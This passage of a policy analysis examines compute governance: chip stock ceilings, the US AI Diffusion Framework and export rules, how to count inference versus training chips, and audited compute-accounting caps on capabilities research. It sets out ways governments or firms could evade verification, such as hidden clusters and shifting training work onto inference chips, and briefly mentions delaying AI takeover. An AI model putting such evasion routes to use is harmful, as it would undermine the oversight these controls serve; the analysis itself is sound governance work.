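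The rule divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could have as many chips as they liked. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. All other countries, including India and many NATO members, faced quantity limits.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs American export controls, set these limits in total processing performance, or TPP (BIS 2025). A chip's TPP is its speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,824 in both 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. The table converts the limits to H100-equivalents.

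| Who received the chips | Limit | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| All licensed buyers in one country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million TPP | 50,000 |
| The same, if the country gave the United States security assurances | Up to 1.58 billion TPP | 100,000 |
| A company approved for one country | 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| An American or allied company approved for most countries | 7% of its computing power in any one country in the middle group, and 25% in all of them together | Depends on the company |
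| An American company with the same approval | At least 50% of its computing power in the United States | Depends on the company |
| A small buyer, without a licence | 26.9 million TPP a year | 1,700 |

The percentage limits applied together. An American company with a million H100-equivalents had to keep at least 500,000 at home. It could put up to 250,000 in the middle group of countries, but no more than 70,000 in any one of them, so it needed at least four countries to use the full allowance. It could put the remaining 250,000 in allied countries or keep them at home.

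By contrast, the limits on countries and companies were cumulative. Chips that an approved local company imported did not count towards its country's allocation. Suppose a country had given assurances and hosted two approved local companies and three American companies that each owned a million H100-equivalents. By 2027 it could have had 100,000 chips under its own allocation, 640,000 through the local companies and 210,000 through the American ones. The total of 950,000 is 19 times the basic allocation of 50,000.

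Because the caps were percentages, the allowances also grew with the company. If one of the American companies doubled its total, its allowance in that country would double to 140,000. The framework therefore controlled where computing power went and under what security conditions, but it did not limit the world total. Like START, it layered its limits, but START also capped each side's total warheads.

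The framework also limited training runs by requiring approved companies to get permission before training the most advanced closed models outside the allied group. They could still rent out chips for inference or sell access to models over the internet, so a country that had reached its chip allocation could keep using American AI.

Nvidia and the software company Oracle strongly opposed the rule, which Oracle called the most destructive ever to hit the American technology industry. Both companies argued that buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers. The administration replied that China could not yet export many advanced chips because it could not meet its own demand. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, reports that the Commerce Department has now formally repealed the framework. Its allocations ran to the end of 2027, so the repeal leaves unknown how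 well they would have held up.

### Owner, location or user

A ceiling can apply to the chips inside a country's borders, the chips its companies own, or the chips its companies use. The choice matters most for rented chips. If a Chinese company rents 100,000 chips in Malaysia from an American cloud provider, a ceiling based on location counts them as Malaysian and one based on ownership counts them as American. Neither counts them as Chinese, although a Chinese company controls what they do.

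The United States has been moving towards considering who uses the chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other embargoed countries. It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

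A treaty could count a rented chip against both the host country and the renter's country. This would overstate the world total, but it would stop either country from using the other's allowance to exceed its own. Short rentals would still be hard to count, because a customer may use 10,000 chips for one afternoon. MIRI's draft lets countries outside the agreement rent chips in member countries under the usual monitoring, though it notes that members could ban this.

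A company could get around a ceiling on its own holdings by creating subsidiaries, so the Diffusion Framework counted the chips of parent and subsidiary companies together. A later American draft counted the chips a single company owned in one country. TrendForce, a market research firm, reports that under the draft, the host government would have had to take part in approving more than 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips under one owner. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft before issuing it, according to Fudan University.

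### Equal numbers or ratios

Equal ceilings are easy to explain, but they affect countries very differently. Under the Diffusion Framework, India had the same basic allocation as Luxembourg. A ceiling of five million chips each for the United States and China would let China more than quadruple its holdings, while the United States would have to retire over half of its own. Retiring five million chips would mean giving up more than $150 billion of hardware at the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100.

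A freeze at current holdings would spare the United States that expense but preserve its lead of at least nine to one. The naval powers accepted unequal ratios in 1922, but Japan later left the system. A compromise might let China's ceiling rise faster than America's over several years, though it would be easier to win support for this in Beijing than in Washington.

The United States has already used a ratio in its export rules. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a company seeking a licence to sell certain chips to China had to show that its shipments there would not exceed 50% of its shipments of the same product to American customers. Nvidia's H200 was among the most powerful eligible chips. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that the American total starts from the chip's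 first commercial shipment.

CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated that this ratio could let China buy up to 850,000 H200s. It assumed that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, 85% of them to American customers. That would be a large purchase compared with the 1.12 million chips Epoch AI attributes to China.

This kind of ratio is a poor substitute for a stock ceiling. Each chip model has its own allowance, so a new eligible model raises the total allowed. The American figure also includes every chip sold since launch, even those that have broken. A treaty ratio would have to compare what each country holds.

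### The first inventory

Any ceiling needs an initial count of chips, and the date of that count affects what countries do beforehand. At recent growth rates, the world's stock would more than double during a year of negotiations. If the ceiling depends on holdings at signing, every government has a reason to buy chips during the negotiations. The Diffusion Framework did not count chips exported before 2025, which rewarded anyone who had stocked up early.

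Negotiators could choose a date before the talks began and reconstruct holdings on that date from sales records. They would also have to watch for countries overstating or understating their holdings. Under a freeze, a country gains by declaring chips it does not have, because it can acquire them later, while under a fixed numerical limit it gains by hiding chips.

### Faster replacements and broken chips

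A limit on the number of chips would soon become much less effective as chips improved. Kumar and Manning used a forecast in which the number of chips grows 1.35-fold a year and their efficiency grows 1.65-fold. If efficiency improved at that rate and owners kept replacing old chips with new ones, the same number of chips would have about 4.5 times the computing power after three years.

If the ceiling is measured in H100-equivalents, an owner at the limit who installs one B200 has to retire at least two H100s. If the new chips start running before inspectors have confirmed that the old ones were destroyed, the owner temporarily exceeds the ceiling and may be tempted to keep both.

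MIRI's draft counts broken chips until inspectors certify their destruction, and it forbids owners to salvage or resell the parts without permission. The Diffusion Framework was far more lenient with approved local companies. It did not count chips that they had lost, damaged, moved or resold against their allocations. The companies had to report such chips twice a year, but a report is much weaker evidence than supervised destruction.

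The difference could be large. If a country with a million H100-equivalents wrote off 5% of them in a year and secretly kept those running, it would have 50,000 uncounted chips, enough to complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about eight months. MIRI's rule requires some storage space and paperwork from an honest owner, which seems a small burden. It is harsher on someone who has truly lost a chip, since nobody can certify that a missing chip was destroyed, but inspectors should worry about missing chips.

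### Registers and the chips nobody has found

To enforce a ceiling, inspectors need to know where each chip is. MIRI's register would list the chips' locations and the connections between them, and owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving a chip. A ceiling on total holdings would also have to cover the small clusters that this register leaves out.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes first giving each advanced chip a unique identifier and a registry entry, then recording every time a chip changes hands and conducting random audits. Only countries that accepted international safeguards could import such chips. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, whereas 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide produce each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control.

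These measures work best for new chips. Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million existing chips to a particular company, including 1.12 million in China and 3.36 million held by smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

A million chips is about 5% of the world's stock. If the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year and factories register every new chip, that share will fall to 0.7% within two years. A single owner of all million chips would still need only twelve days for a run of 10^27 FLOP, however much the registered stock grows.

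Under an agreement that stops dangerous training, no one uses registered chips to compete with a hidden project, so that project only has to outdo other hidden projects. Its share of the world's computing power is therefore a less useful guide than it would be in an ordinary competition, where a secret project with 0.7% would probably fall behind.

Lowering the ceiling does not stop chips from being hidden, and it makes any hidden chips larger relative to the permitted stock. Hiding 300,000 chips adds 3% to a permitted stock of ten million but 30% to a stock of one million. Deeper cuts therefore need a more complete register.

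Scher and colleagues say that AI chips typically last only a few years, so the hidden stock should shrink as chips fail, provided no new ones leak out of the supply chain. The danger would therefore be greatest soon after the agreement took effect. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that investigators cannot rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if someone is actively concealing them.

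### The cost to harmless users

The economic objection to a ceiling on total chip holdings is that it restricts translation software and medical research as much as the training of a dangerous model. Under Kumar and Manning's assumptions, most AI computing power goes to uses other than training new models for release. A ceiling would also raise the price of computing, and the users with the least money would drop out first. A government weapons project could outbid a hospital, so the ceiling might stop harmless work while dangerous work continued.

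This drawback is the main reason Scher and colleagues would let chip production continue and monitor what the chips do. Their optional limit on yearly production is meant to leave room for replacing old chips and for modest growth in approved uses.

Supporters of a ceiling can reply that it need not cut existing services, because it could start above current holdings and slow only their growth. Software improvements would also let the same chips do more. By Epoch AI's figures, a unit of computing power supported about 1.8 times as much work by AI agents in November 2026 as a year earlier. A treaty that also restricted research on algorithms, as MIRI's would, might reduce such gains.

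A better reason to accept a ceiling, even though it prevents some harmless use, is that monitoring may fail. If a government expelled inspectors, the number of chips it held would determine how much it could do before others responded. A ceiling would add little protection if inspectors could always tell training from inference, so how much harmless use is worth giving up for it depends on how far governments trust the inspectors.

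## Inference chips and training chips under one ceiling

A ceiling on total holdings needs a rule for how much each chip counts. Some chips run finished models well but are slow at training new ones. If these chips counted for less, a country could offer more AI services without being allowed more training power. This works only if the chips are poor at training and stay that way.

### What makes a chip suitable for each job

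IFP, a Washington think tank, says in its report *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) that training speed usually depends on how fast a chip does arithmetic, and inference speed on how fast it can read from memory. During training, a chip processes many tokens at once, so it uses each parameter it reads from memory in many calculations. During inference, a chatbot writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters again for each token.

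Suppose a model has 30 billion parameters stored in 8 bits each, so it takes up 30 gigabytes. An H100 has a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, which lets it read the whole model about 112 times per second. Each token requires one such read, so the chip can generate at most about 112 tokens per second for one user. The arithmetic for those tokens uses only about 0.3% of the chip's 8-bit computing speed.

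Companies use more of a chip's idle arithmetic capacity by serving many users together, since the chip can read the parameters once for all of them. With enough users, arithmetic speed becomes the limit again. Arithmetic speed also matters more when a model reads a long question, because the chip can process all the question's tokens together.

Shorter number formats speed up both training and inference but cause more calculation errors. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, while the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, goes no lower than 8-bit. As of December 2025, IFP had found no evidence that any developer had used 4-bit arithmetic for large-scale training. A chip that is fast only at 4-bit arithmetic would therefore suit inference better than training, at least until training methods improve.

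Training also needs fast links between chips. Nvidia's own links are over ten times faster than the standard connection that Huawei used with its Ascend 910C, according to Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute*. Huawei has since developed a faster connection. Inference benefits from fast links mainly when a model is too large for one chip.

### Chips sold for inference

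A treaty could not rely on names or advertising to separate inference chips from training chips. Several companies market chips mainly for inference, including Groq, whose chips keep the model in very fast memory on the chip itself, and Qualcomm, which announced its AI200 in 2025 for sale in 2026. Google says it designed its Ironwood chip, introduced in 2025, for inference, but it also offers the chip for training. Amazon's Trainium chips, despite their name, also run finished models.

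Three Nvidia chips show how different the hardware can be. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, gives the H20's specifications.

| | H100 | H200 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed, trillion FLOP/s | 989 | 989 | 148 |
| H100-equivalents | 1 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 80 | 141 | 96 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 3.35 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Bandwidth compared with the H100 | 1 | 1.43 | 1.19 |

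The H200 is better than the H100 at inference and just as good at training, because it combines the same processor with more and faster memory. In June 2025 the AI company xAI had 50,000 H200s in its Colossus computing centre, along with 150,000 H100s. A treaty that gave the H200 less weight because it is good at inference would undercount one of the best training chips of its generation.

The H20 is much closer to a real inference chip. Nvidia cut its arithmetic speed to less than a sixth of the H100's but gave it faster memory. According to ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20*, its peak inference speed is 20% higher than the H100's in tokens per second, and the wait between tokens is 25% shorter when it serves few users at once. The 20% gain roughly matches its advantage in memory bandwidth. With the 30-billion-parameter model, the H20 would reach the limit of its arithmetic speed at around 40 simultaneous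 users, and an H100 serving more than that would overtake it. This estimate leaves out the memory each conversation takes up, and including it would favor the H20.

The H20 can be used for training despite its slow arithmetic. Scher and colleagues assume that H100s run at half of their full speed in 8-bit arithmetic. On the same assumption, 1,000 H20s would complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 78 days, compared with about 12 for 1,000 H100s. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take 100,000 H20s more than two years. The same chip could therefore be a serious threat to MIRI's cap on training runs but a minor one to Aguirre's.

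A large memory is also useful for training. A common training method stores about 16 bytes per parameter, compared with one or two bytes for inference. Training a model with 70 billion parameters this way would need more than 1,100 gigabytes, which 12 H20s could hold but 12 H100s could not.

### The American export rules as a test

Since 2022, the United States has tried to keep China from buying chips suited to training advanced AI. Its first rule covered chips that were both fast and well connected. Nvidia responded with the H800, which matched the H100's arithmetic speed for AI but had slower links between chips. DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, so the slower links had not made the chip unsuitable for training.

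In October 2023 the government dropped the test of links between chips and added one for performance density. A chip's performance density is its total processing performance (TPP) divided by the area of its silicon in square millimetres. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the density test was meant to stop buyers from replacing a few large chips with many small ones. The thresholds below come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

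| TPP | Performance density | Sale of a data-centre chip to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence required |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence required |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Advance notice, with 25 days for the government to object |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Advance notice, with 25 days for the government to object |

The rule exempted chips below 4,800 TPP that were neither designed nor marketed for data centres.

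The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. Its die area is about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 2.9, also just under the relevant threshold. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that Nvidia had samples by 9 November 2023, eight days before the rule took effect. The rule did not limit memory bandwidth. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, Lennart Heim explained that Nvidia had put some of the best memory then available on a chip that complied with the controls.

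The 2023 thresholds limited training power. A Chinese company needed almost seven H20s to match the arithmetic speed of one H100, and each H20 used a large piece of silicon. But the thresholds did almost nothing to limit inference, which was becoming more important to AI development.

American policy on the H20 then reversed twice. The government banned sales to China in April 2025, then within months allowed them again in return for a 15% fee (discussed in *H20s to China + 15% with Chris Miller and Lennart Heim*, Miller, Heim and Schneider, 2025). Chinese regulators later banned imports of the H20, apparently to help domestic chipmakers.

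In January 2026 the United States began to consider sales of the H200 case by case. The H200 has over six times the H20's processing power, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. To qualify for this review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Those limits are about 1.3 times the H100's processing performance and 1.9 times its memory bandwidth. The new rule therefore allowed much more processing performance than the old one, but it also limited memory bandwidth.

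BIS also wrote definitions that a treaty could borrow. The bandwidth total includes memory packaged with the processor and memory mounted separately. The exporter may leave out memory that the chip reaches over a link, but only if it counts that bandwidth in a separate figure for the chip's links. The rule sets no limit on the link figure, so a treaty would have to add one. Before each shipment, an independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips for processing performance, memory and link speed. A treaty body could run the same tests without learning anything about how the owner will use the chips.

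The November 2026 rule on remote access requires a licence for chips going to data centres that provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP. According to Morrison Foerster, this total includes linked data centres. The threshold equals about 758 H100s, which could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in about 15 days. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives both training and running advanced models as reasons for the rule, so the agency no longer treats inference as harmless.

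The threshold still measures only arithmetic speed. If a treaty applied it to every type of chip, a site could have 758 H100s or about 5,070 H20s, and the H20s would have the same total arithmetic speed but eight times the total memory bandwidth.

The new rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. This exemption depends on how customers use the chips, and a customer who promises to run only recommender systems could train a language model on the same chips the next day.

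### One pool for all chips

The simplest treaty rule would count every chip by its speed. A ceiling of one million H100-equivalents would then allow one million H100s, one million H200s or 6.7 million H20s. Whatever mix the holder chose, its chips could do about as much training as one million H100s. Inspectors would need to know only how many chips of each type the holder has and how fast each type is.

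This rule already favours inference chips. The 6.7 million H20s would have as much memory bandwidth as eight million H100s, so for some services the holder could generate about eight times as much text. Buying so many more chips would take more money and factory capacity, but the treaty would allow it.

Negotiators who worry about inference itself could count each chip by its speed or its memory bandwidth, whichever is higher compared with an H100. An H20 would then count as 1.19 and an H200 as 1.43. The same ceiling would allow about 840,000 H20s instead of 6.7 million. That would close the gap Nvidia used, but it would reduce capacity for all uses, including translation services and medical software.

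### A sublimit for chips that can train

A sublimit would keep the overall ceiling and add a lower one for chips capable of training. For example, a country might be allowed one million H100-equivalents, with at most 200,000 in chips that lack reliable restrictions on training. The other 800,000 would have to be in chips that can only run finished models.

If every restriction failed, the country would have one million H100-equivalents of training power, the same as with one pool. Similarly, START's sublimits on heavy missiles could only make the overall ceiling stricter. But failure of the restrictions would shorten breakout time. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, a 10^27 FLOP run would take about 12 days on all the chips, compared with 58 days on the permitted 200,000.

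The country could also get around the sublimit without breaking any restriction. Generating a model's attempts during reinforcement learning is inference, so the country could move that work to its inference chips and use its training chips only to update the parameters.

Let *r* be the share of a run's compute that goes to generating text. The training chips then have to do only the remaining share, 1 − *r*, so they can support a larger total:

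increase in training = 1 ÷ (1 − *r*)

The country can do 1.25 times as much training if *r* is 20%, twice as much if it is 50%, and five times as much if it is 80%. To get the fivefold increase, its inference chips have to do four times as much work as its training chips. In the example, the 800,000 inference H100-equivalents could do exactly that much if they generate text as well as H100s do.

The 80% figure is realistic for some reinforcement learning, since the machines generating text for INTELLECT-2 used four times as much compute as those updating the model. It is probably too high for whole training runs. If 80% also applied to DeepSeek-R1's post-training, which used an estimated fifth of the model's total compute, *r* would be 16% and the increase about 1.2-fold. The sublimit would weaken as developers moved more of their training to reinforcement learning.

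One pool reduces this problem but does not remove it. The holder has to give up some training chips to make room for inference chips, but an H20 can generate up to eight times as much text per H100-equivalent. If 80% of a run were text generation, a holder that put two-thirds of its ceiling into H100s and a third into H20s could do up to 3.3 times as much training as with H100s alone. The gain would be smaller if the chips generated text in large batches, because arithmetic speed would then limit their output.

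### A discount for inference chips

A discount would count an inference chip as only part of its real capacity. START used one to encourage bombers, and a compute treaty could use one to encourage chips that serve customers. The risk depends on how well the discounted chip can train:

leak = true training value ÷ counted value

Both values are relative to an H100. If a chip counts as 0.25 of an H100 but can do 0.6 times as much training as one, the leak is 0.6 ÷ 0.25, or 2.4. Under a ceiling of one million H100 equivalents, a holder that bought only these chips could have four million of them, which together could do as much training as 2.4 million H100s.

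A holder that filled half its ceiling with discounted chips would have 1.7 million H100-equivalents of training power. The treaty could limit this gain by applying the discount to only part of the ceiling, much as START applied its discount to a fixed number of bombers. If discounted chips could fill only a fifth of the ceiling, training power could reach at most 1.28 million H100-equivalents.

Governments would find it hard to agree on how much each chip should count toward the ceiling. Nvidia advertised some Blackwell chips as 30 times better at inference than the H200, but IFP estimated that their advantage per dollar ranged from almost nothing to fivefold, depending on the workload. Each government would prefer the estimate that favoured the chips it already had.

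New software can also change a chip's true training value. Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, is three times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit. IFP estimates that a cluster of H200s provides 70% as much training per dollar as a cluster of B300s, but that this would fall to 20% if developers could train with 4-bit numbers. Suppose a treaty counted a similar chip as 0.25 of an H100 because it trained 0.2 times as fast. If a new 4-bit method tripled its training speed, the leak would rise from 0.8 to 2.4.

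The table compares the three rules under a ceiling of one million H100-equivalents. The last column gives the compute available if every chip is used for training, so it leaves out the gains from moving text generation to inference chips.

| Rule | What a holder could have | What inspectors need to know | Training power if every chip trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pool, counted by speed | One million H100s or 6.7 million H20s | Speed of each type | 1 million |
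| Sublimit of 200,000 | 200,000 for training and 800,000 for inference | Speed, and whether the restrictions work | 1 million |
| Discount to 0.25 for a chip that trains like 0.6 | Four million discounted chips | Speed, and how well each type trains with the latest methods | 2.4 million |

### Can hardware keep a chip to inference?

A sublimit and a deep discount both depend on restrictions that prevent training on inference chips. Such restrictions are hard to build because training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, though training takes about three times as many operations per token.

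In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe one option, a group of 128 chips with fast links inside it and a very slow connection to everything outside. The slow connection can carry text, but training gradients are far too large for it. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the owner's code, and the method would need only minor changes to existing technology.

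Training sends far more data than inference. If the group generated a million tokens per second, at about four bytes each, it would need a connection of 32 megabits per second. Ordinary training sends a gradient at every step, and a 16-bit gradient for a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes. Sending it once over the same connection would take almost ten hours.

Low-communication training greatly weakens the restriction. With the compression used for Covenant-72B, each group could send its update in several minutes and then train alone for much longer. A tighter limit would slow this training, but it couldn't be tightened much before it interfered with the text sent to paying customers. Services that produce images or video would need a faster connection, which would also make training easier.

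A group of 128 chips is also large enough to train a model by itself. If the chips were as fast as H100s, they could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about three months. To support MIRI's cap, the groups would have to be much smaller, perhaps 16 chips, which would make it harder to run large models. Groups of 128 would be small enough for Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP, which they would take about 250 years to reach.

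Chips behind restricted links can still generate text for reinforcement learning, because the links are designed to let text through. The group also needs updated parameters from time to time, and in this example they would take almost ten hours to arrive. Developers can still use attempts from a slightly old model, so the delay would reduce the benefit but probably not remove it.

Another option is to attach a secure processor to each chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work, or control which other chips the chip connects to. A protective case would destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. But they warn that most of the verification methods they examined need years of research, and that governments have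 the resources to attack them.

Scher and colleagues would develop tamper-resistant controls of this kind but start with inspectors who have continuing access to the chips. More precise controls would later let owners use more chips for safe purposes with fewer inspections. Until then, a discount for locked chips would rely on equipment that nobody has shown can withstand tampering by a determined government.

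The firmest restriction would be for manufacturers to build a model's parameters permanently into a chip's circuits, so that the owner could run the model but never change it. Such a chip would normally become outdated quickly, but this would matter less under a treaty that stopped developers from training better models. Even then, the owner could still use the chip to generate training data for another model.

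### Useful services and a line inspectors can check

The case for treating inference chips leniently rests on the purpose of the limits. Leicht argues in *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports* that American controls were meant to stop China from developing frontier AI, and that the H20 alone is not enough to develop it. On this argument, banning the chip would go beyond the controls' purpose and might upset an arrangement that favoured the United States. Leicht presents this as the best argument for exports without fully endorsing it. A treaty's supporters could similarly argue that a hospital's transcription service should not count against the same allowance as a laboratory's next model.

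IFP's *The H20 Problem* argued the opposite, calling for export controls to cover inference chips because inference had become central to training models and making them more capable. The growth of reinforcement learning supports this view, because chips that never update a model's parameters can still do much of the computation in training.

The choice also depends on how well inspectors can tell what the chips are doing. If they can reliably distinguish serving customers from generating text for training, the treaty can allow many more inference chips. Otherwise, it has to limit chips by what they could do, as START did when it counted missiles as fully loaded even if they carried fewer warheads. Counting by speed is the easiest of the three rules to check, and it already lets a country that buys chips like the H20 provide far more inference under the same ceiling than one that buys H100s.

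An additional discount therefore seems hard to justify unless tests show that the chip trains poorly even for its speed. In that case, a treaty could count the chip at the highest training performance that independent laboratories get from it. A chip with 0.6 times the training performance of an H100 would count as 0.6, so a ceiling equivalent to one million H100s would allow about 1.7 million of these chips instead of four million. Their combined training performance would stay at that of one million H100s.

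## Accounting for every chip-hour

Whichever way a treaty counts chips, the register gives inspectors a fixed total to compare with what the owner says the chips did. A chip running for an hour provides one chip-hour, and nobody can get more than 24 of them out of a chip in a day. Over any period, the two sides of this sum should therefore balance:

registered chips × hours = training + inference + research + idle time

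Suppose a company has 10,000 H100-equivalents on the register. In 30 days, those chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. The company declares 1.5 million for training, 4 million for inference, 800,000 for research and 500,000 for idle time, which leaves 400,000 unexplained. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 281,000 chip-hours, so the gap is large enough for an undeclared run that breaks MIRI's cap.

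Inspectors who enforced only a run cap would miss this gap, because they would review only the runs the company had declared, and every one of those might be legal. A stock ceiling alone would not reveal it either, because the company has no more chips than it is allowed. To find the gap, inspectors need a reliable chip count and a full set of declarations for the same period. Even then, the check covers only registered chips. A hidden cluster's chip-hours would be missing from both the available total and the declared total, so the two would still match.

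Scher and Thiergart call the method compute accounting. A data centre records what its chips did, lets outside inspectors check the record, and shows that the unaccounted chip-hours are too few for a violation. The accounting doesn't have to be exact, but inspectors have to know how large the error could be, which is hard to establish with most ways of identifying a chip's work.

### Dean and Larsen's proposal

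In November 2026, Dean and Larsen of the AI Futures Project proposed a version of this accounting for companies in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. AI companies would regularly publish audited reports on how they use their compute, and then move much of it away from capabilities research (work that makes AI more capable).

The company starts by logging every job its chips run. Each entry gives the type of chip, the hours used, when the job ran and the person or customer responsible. Entries for research also list the code and datasets, while entries for inference list the model, the tokens and whether the output feeds into training. The log links each research job to any jobs it starts and to any AI agent that started it, so an auditor can follow a project from one job to the next.

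The company then converts the hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and separates capabilities research from everything else. AI classifiers do some of the sorting and people do the rest. The company also estimates idle time from breakdowns, spare chips, and new racks not yet in use.

Next it publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks. The report explains the method, estimates the error rate and lists discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that the company did not count as capabilities research, weighted towards those that used the most compute. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing this information first in the safety framework that companies release under California's SB 53, and later in financial disclosures or another channel where false statements carry real penalties.

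An outside auditor verifies the report. According to *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), the auditor has to confirm both that the company used its visible compute as it claims and that it has no other compute in use. A chip register helps most with the second task.

Once the reports are reliable, a government could cap the share of compute that goes to capabilities research, or companies could limit it themselves. The table shows Dean and Larsen's example of a company before and after such a shift.

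| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |
| **Total counted as capabilities** | **66%** | **20%** |

The total in the bottom row also includes customer requests that feed into later training, which take 2% of the company's compute before the shift.

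This kind of limit moves chips to other work instead of switching them off. The company in the example has 2.7 times as much compute for its customers, whereas a tight stock ceiling would leave less for them. IFP has similarly proposed moving compute and staff to applications or safer research, but only after automated AI research crosses a threshold for severe risk.

### A delay of about a year

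In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap would cause a one-year delay in the intelligence explosion, a rapid feedback loop in which AI does the research that improves AI. The estimate assumes that the cap starts in January 2027, about six weeks after publication, which would leave very little time to build the logs and appoint auditors. They call the estimate rough and say they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal.

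Simple arithmetic gives a similar answer. Going from 66% to 15% would cut the example company's capabilities compute 4.4-fold. Epoch AI reported that world compute grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026. If the company's total compute grew at that rate, its capabilities compute would return to its old level in about 19 months. Its researchers would keep working in the meantime, so the delay to AI progress should be somewhat shorter.

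How much shorter depends on what research needs most. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which labour can be human or AI:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

With the same amount of labour, a 4.4-fold cut in compute would roughly halve the rate of software progress. Progress would slow further if AI agents did much of the labour, because their computation would also have to fit under the cap.

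The delay would be this long only if finding better algorithms takes a lot of experimental compute. If AI agents could find improvements with very few experiments, the cap would cause a shorter delay. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) also assumes that algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute, and acknowledges that people may dispute this. In its model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of AI's time horizon, which is the length of task that AI can complete, measured in human working time.

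That model suggests that a use-share limit would delay progress by a fixed period but would not slow the growth that follows, because research compute could still grow with the company's chips. It also suggests that a stock ceiling that held back the number of chips would slow the growth itself.

Larsen and Dean think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to negotiate something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's agreement. The AI Futures Project wrote in August 2026 that most of the time gained from a constant share comes while AI is still relatively weak. Extra time would be more valuable later, when the risks are greater and more capable AI can help with safety research.

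### Many small experiments

MIRI's run cap alone would let a company with 100,000 H100-equivalents look for better training methods in about 310,000 small runs a year, each just under 10^22 FLOP. Under a 15% use-share limit, the company could do about 47,000 of these runs, and fewer if it also trained a large model. Auditors would not have to decide which experiments belong to the same run, because all of them would count toward the same limit.

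If a rule only delays large training runs, companies can keep improving their methods while they wait. Lifland calls the result a software overhang. A rival could steal the unused methods in the meantime, and capabilities may jump when the next run gets approval.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to roughly estimate this effect. In the model, postponing a pre-training run by six weeks while research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

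The essay is a reply to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who would rather block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He also proposes a 60-to-90-day waiting period before a company may use a much more capable model to help build its successors. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

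*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates compute caps as about as good as waiting periods, or slightly better. Its preferred policy combines the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more effect in the long run. A waiting period also requires chip-hour accounting, since auditors have to know that no internal research job used the new model.

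All these delay estimates come from the model of one group that was already campaigning for compute caps, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. It is easier to accept the general point that a company loses much less when one run is delayed by six weeks and its experiments continue than when it has to give up three-quarters of its experiments.

### Defining capabilities research

Under a use-share limit, people have to argue about what the work is for instead of where a run ends. Dean and Larsen count any compute that makes models more capable toward the cap, even if the same work also improves safety. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training better models, and running AI agents inside the company to help with any of these. They admit they can't give a crisp definition, but they think the exact line matters little as long as the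 work outside the cap can't greatly improve the company's models.

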